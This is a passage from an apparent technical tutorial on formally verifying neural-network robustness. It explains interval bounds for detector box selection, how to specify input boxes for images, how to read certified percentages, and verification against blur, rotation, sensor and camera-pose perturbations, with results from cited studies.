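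Intervals can still bound the selection. Overlap is the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two rectangles have the same height, one spanning 10 to 30 and the other 14 to 34, with each of these edges uncertain by 1. The shared width is between 14 and 18, and the total width is between 22 and 26. These widths depend on different edges, so the overlap lies between 14/26 ≈ 0.54 and 18/22 ≈ 0.82. This range is entirely above a limit of 0.5, so the detector never keeps both rectangles. If their confidence scores range from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.75 to 0.90, either may score higher and be kept, so the reported left edge can jump from about 10 to about 14.

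A suitable specification avoids the jump. The detector suppresses a rectangle only if it keeps another that overlaps it by more than the limit. So if one rectangle's confidence stays above the threshold throughout the input box, the output always contains that rectangle or one that overlaps it by more than the limit. Proving this requires only a lower bound on that rectangle's confidence, which linear bounds and branch and bound can provide. Proving that the reported edges stay within a narrow range is harder, because the verifier must also bound every rectangle that the detector could report.

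## What should the intervals describe when the input is an image?

The methods described so far assume that the box has already been chosen. With tabular data, an engineer can often write it down directly, because each column measures a named quantity. Grimm and colleagues could require their braking network to do nothing at speeds of 50 to 60 and distances of 150 to 200 because a safety requirement would mention both quantities. Nobody can write a similar requirement for the brightness of the pixel in row 14, column 9. That pixel may show road in one picture and a pedestrian's coat in the next, so limiting its range doesn't specify a driving situation.

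### Boxes over named columns

Some early verification benchmarks also had named inputs. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), a network uses six inputs, including the second vehicle's speed and both vehicles' rotation speeds, to predict whether two vehicles will collide. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* lists 188 properties for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, based on descriptions of scenarios.

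Even with named columns, some points in a box can be meaningless. The box that Grimm and colleagues chose for the Iris species setosa includes petals of width zero. Categories cause more trouble. Suppose three columns encode a colour, with a 1 in the column for the right colour and 0 in the others. If each column ranges from 0 to 1, three of the box's eight corners are the only points that stand for a colour. A proof over the whole box still holds for the three real colours, but a counterexample at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would be useless. Verifying one box per colour is safer, although ten such features would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes.

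### A box around one picture

For images, researchers usually start from one test picture and let every pixel change by up to a fixed radius. In a stored picture with 256 brightness levels, a radius of 2/255 lets a pixel stay the same or become up to two levels darker or brighter, which gives five possible values. A radius of 8/255 gives 17. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the smaller radius allows up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, stored pictures.

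Yet all of them look nearly the same. Brightening the whole picture by three steps, about 1 per cent of the full range, puts it outside the box. Shifting it sideways by one pixel usually does too, because a pixel at a sharp edge can then change from black to white.

A larger box would include the shifted picture, but it would also let every pixel along the edge take any brightness independently of its neighbours. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that such a box contains far more pictures than a moving camera can produce, and that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

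### Reading a certified percentage

Verifiers analyse each test image separately, so a certified accuracy of 65 per cent on 100 images means 65 proofs, each covering a small box around one image. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these boxes, where none of the proofs apply.

If new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, about 65 per cent of them should pass the same check. With only 100 test images, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 55 to 74 per cent. A different camera or season could make the estimate wrong. An engineer could also run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives, but without a correct label this would prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the box, not that it is correct.

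### Turning a blur into one number

Many realistic changes to an image depend on only a few numbers, and an engineer can state intervals for them. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) do this for blur, sharpening and camera shake in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*.

Each of these effects is a convolution. The smallest diagonal camera shake replaces every pixel with the mean of itself and two diagonal neighbours. Its 3×3 kernel has 1/3 at the top right, centre and bottom left, and 0 elsewhere. The kernel that leaves a picture unchanged has 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere. Brückner and Lomuscio introduce a strength z between 0 and 1 and move in a straight line from the second kernel to the first:

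- centre weight: 1 − 2z/3
- top-right and bottom-left weights: z/3
- all other weights: 0

This kernel can be written as A·z + B, where B is the unchanged kernel and A holds the coefficients of z. Because convolution is linear, applying the kernel to a picture I gives

(I ∗ A)·z + I ∗ B.

The image is fixed, so both convolutions produce fixed arrays of numbers. In the 3×3 image from the section on interval propagation, the centre pixel is 0.9, the top-right pixel is 0.7 and the bottom-left pixel is 0.6. The centre value of I ∗ B is 0.9, and that of I ∗ A is (0.7 + 0.6)/3 − 2 × 0.9/3 = −0.167, so the blurred centre pixel is 0.9 − 0.167z. At full strength (z = 1), it falls to 0.733, the mean of the three pixels.

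Every pixel gets a formula of this kind, and together the formulas make up an affine layer with one input, z. The verifier places this layer in front of the network and checks the specification for, say, 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.4. The equation-system method could use the same layer, since it adds only one linear equation per pixel and leaves the solver a single free variable. But the method would still need the equations for the network's own neurons, which cause its problems of scale.

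### Why cutting the input works again

Halving the interval for z halves the range of every pixel, while halving one of the 784 pixel intervals hardly changes the bounds. Ten rounds of halving produce at most 1,024 pieces, each about a thousandth of the original width.

The pixels also stay linked through z, so a verifier that keeps z in its formulas loses less precision to the dependency problem than one that starts with a separate interval for each pixel.

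Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with an earlier one by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel range independently between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. In the 3×3 image, the centre pixel would range from 0.1 to 0.9, while the diagonal shake needs only 0.733 to 0.9. A proof by the earlier method would be much broader, covering every kernel of that size with non-negative weights that add up to 1. But the method verified none of 197 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, even with 3×3 kernels. It found counterexamples for nearly all of them, though these may be images that no single blur can produce.

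The new method was run on 45 MNIST problems and on 50 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters. These are the numbers proved robust when the strength could take any value from 0 to 1:

| Effect | MNIST, 3×3 kernel | MNIST, 9×9 kernel | ResNet18, 3×3 kernel | ResNet18, 9×9 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (mean of the whole window) | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 44 | 16 | 40 | 17 |
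| Camera shake at 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |

With strengths up to 0.2, the verifier proved at least 42 of the MNIST problems and 44 of the ResNet18 ones for every effect and kernel size. It never ran out of time at any strength, and it found a counterexample in every case it didn't prove. The ResNet18 runs averaged one to five minutes per image. Kernel size and strength affected the results much more than network size did, whereas network size usually matters more with pixel boxes.

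These proofs cover only the blends in the formula. At z = 0.5, a nine-pixel shake gives the centre pixel a weight of 0.56 and the other eight 0.06 each. A real five-pixel shake gives five pixels a weight of 0.2 each, so it needs a separate proof, as does a shake at 60°. A camera also rounds each blurred pixel to a whole brightness step. To cover this rounding, the verifier would have to add a pixel box with a radius of half a step. That would bring back thousands of independent inputs, though with very narrow intervals.

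### Rotation and interpolation

Rotation also has a single parameter, the angle, but the pixels don't depend on it linearly. To fill in a pixel of the rotated picture, software finds the matching place in the original, which usually lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation then mixes the four values according to distance. Suppose the place is 30 per cent of the way from left to right and 60 per cent of the way down, and the four pixels are 0.2 and 0.8 above 0.4 and 1.0. The result is

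0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.5.

As the rotation angle changes, the point in the original image that determines a pixel's value moves along an arc, passing from one group of four pixels to the next. The pixel's value therefore follows a curve that can have kinks, as Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. A verifier has to bound this curve for every pixel before it can analyze the network.

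Singh and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in 2019, using interval arithmetic on the rotation procedure. They took one handwritten 3, let every pixel change by up to 0.001, and then allowed any rotation from −45 to 65 degrees. They tried four ways of dividing the angles:

| Pixel boxes passed to the network | Angle intervals used to compute each box | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
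| 1 | 10,000 | no |
| 220 | 1 | no |
| 220 | 300 | yes, in 8 minutes |

The second attempt failed even though it computed each pixel's range quite precisely, because a single box lets the pixels vary independently. In the last attempt, each box covered only half a degree of rotation. A pixel ten pixels from the centre moves about 0.09 pixels over half a degree, but more than one pixel over six degrees, which is enough to turn black into white at a sharp edge.

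Newer methods bound each pixel's value between two lines that vary with the angle, which preserves part of the link between pixels. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe a fast version in *Certified geometric robustness*. For the lower line, they compute the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fit a line below those values. The true value might still fall below the line between samples, so they lower the line by a safety margin. Suppose the gap between the true value and the line changes by at most 0.2 per degree, and they check the midpoints of ten equal parts of a one-degree interval. Every angle is then within 0.05 degrees of a checked one, so lowering the line by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is enough, provided the line was not above the true value at any midpoint.

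On 100 MNIST images with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, this method certified 86 per cent with six-degree intervals and 98 per cent with one-degree intervals. The network classified 98 per cent of the unrotated images correctly, so the second result can't be improved. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, it certified 65 per cent, while the network's ordinary accuracy was 74 per cent.

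Plain pixel intervals are faster to compute, and *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this to split the parameters very finely. When Cohen and colleagues tested FGV, an interval-based tool, on the same CIFAR-10 network, it certified only 23 per cent, even with ten million angle intervals. On a different network trained for FGV, both tools certified about 63 per cent.

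### Parameters from a real sensor

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to an airborne wildfire detector, a small convolutional network with three max-pooling layers. They add the infrared pattern of a fire to a real background, multiply the pattern by a factor between 1 and 2, and require that the detector's score never falls below its value when the factor is 1. As with blur, this takes one affine layer with one input. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases in under five minutes each, proving 1,134 and finding counterexamples for 877. In those 877 cases, a stronger fire can get a lower score, although the score may still be high enough to raise the alarm.

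Their second requirement has four parameters: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the spread of the sensor's blur, and the fire's intensity. The detector must raise the alarm throughout the box formed by the four intervals. The verifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and left 1,251 undecided after four hours each on a GPU. Halving each interval ten times gives 2⁴⁰ boxes, about 1.1 trillion, so splitting can take a lot of computation even with few parameters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because the blur also adds nonlinear layers. The manufacturer's blur formula contains operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it, and the proofs apply to this imitation. Its errors on validation data were below the sensor's noise, but nobody has yet proved a limit on them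 over the whole box.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes its parameters from a generative model trained on pictures from a vehicle's front camera. The model also learns brightness changes and motion blur as features. A proof over these parameters covers only pictures that the model can generate.

Durand and colleagues use the camera's position and angles as parameters. Their formula relates two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, and they bound the resulting pixel values in much the same way as for rotation. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16 per cent of test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres and 1 per cent when it could turn by one degree. They attribute these low rates to a weakness in the classifier, but loose pixel bounds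 may also explain some of the failures to certify.

When a camera turns, it captures part of the scene that the original picture doesn't contain, so software simulating the turn has to fill in those pixels. On CIFAR-10 with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the certified share was 34 per cent with a black border and 42 per cent with a border that mirrored the picture.
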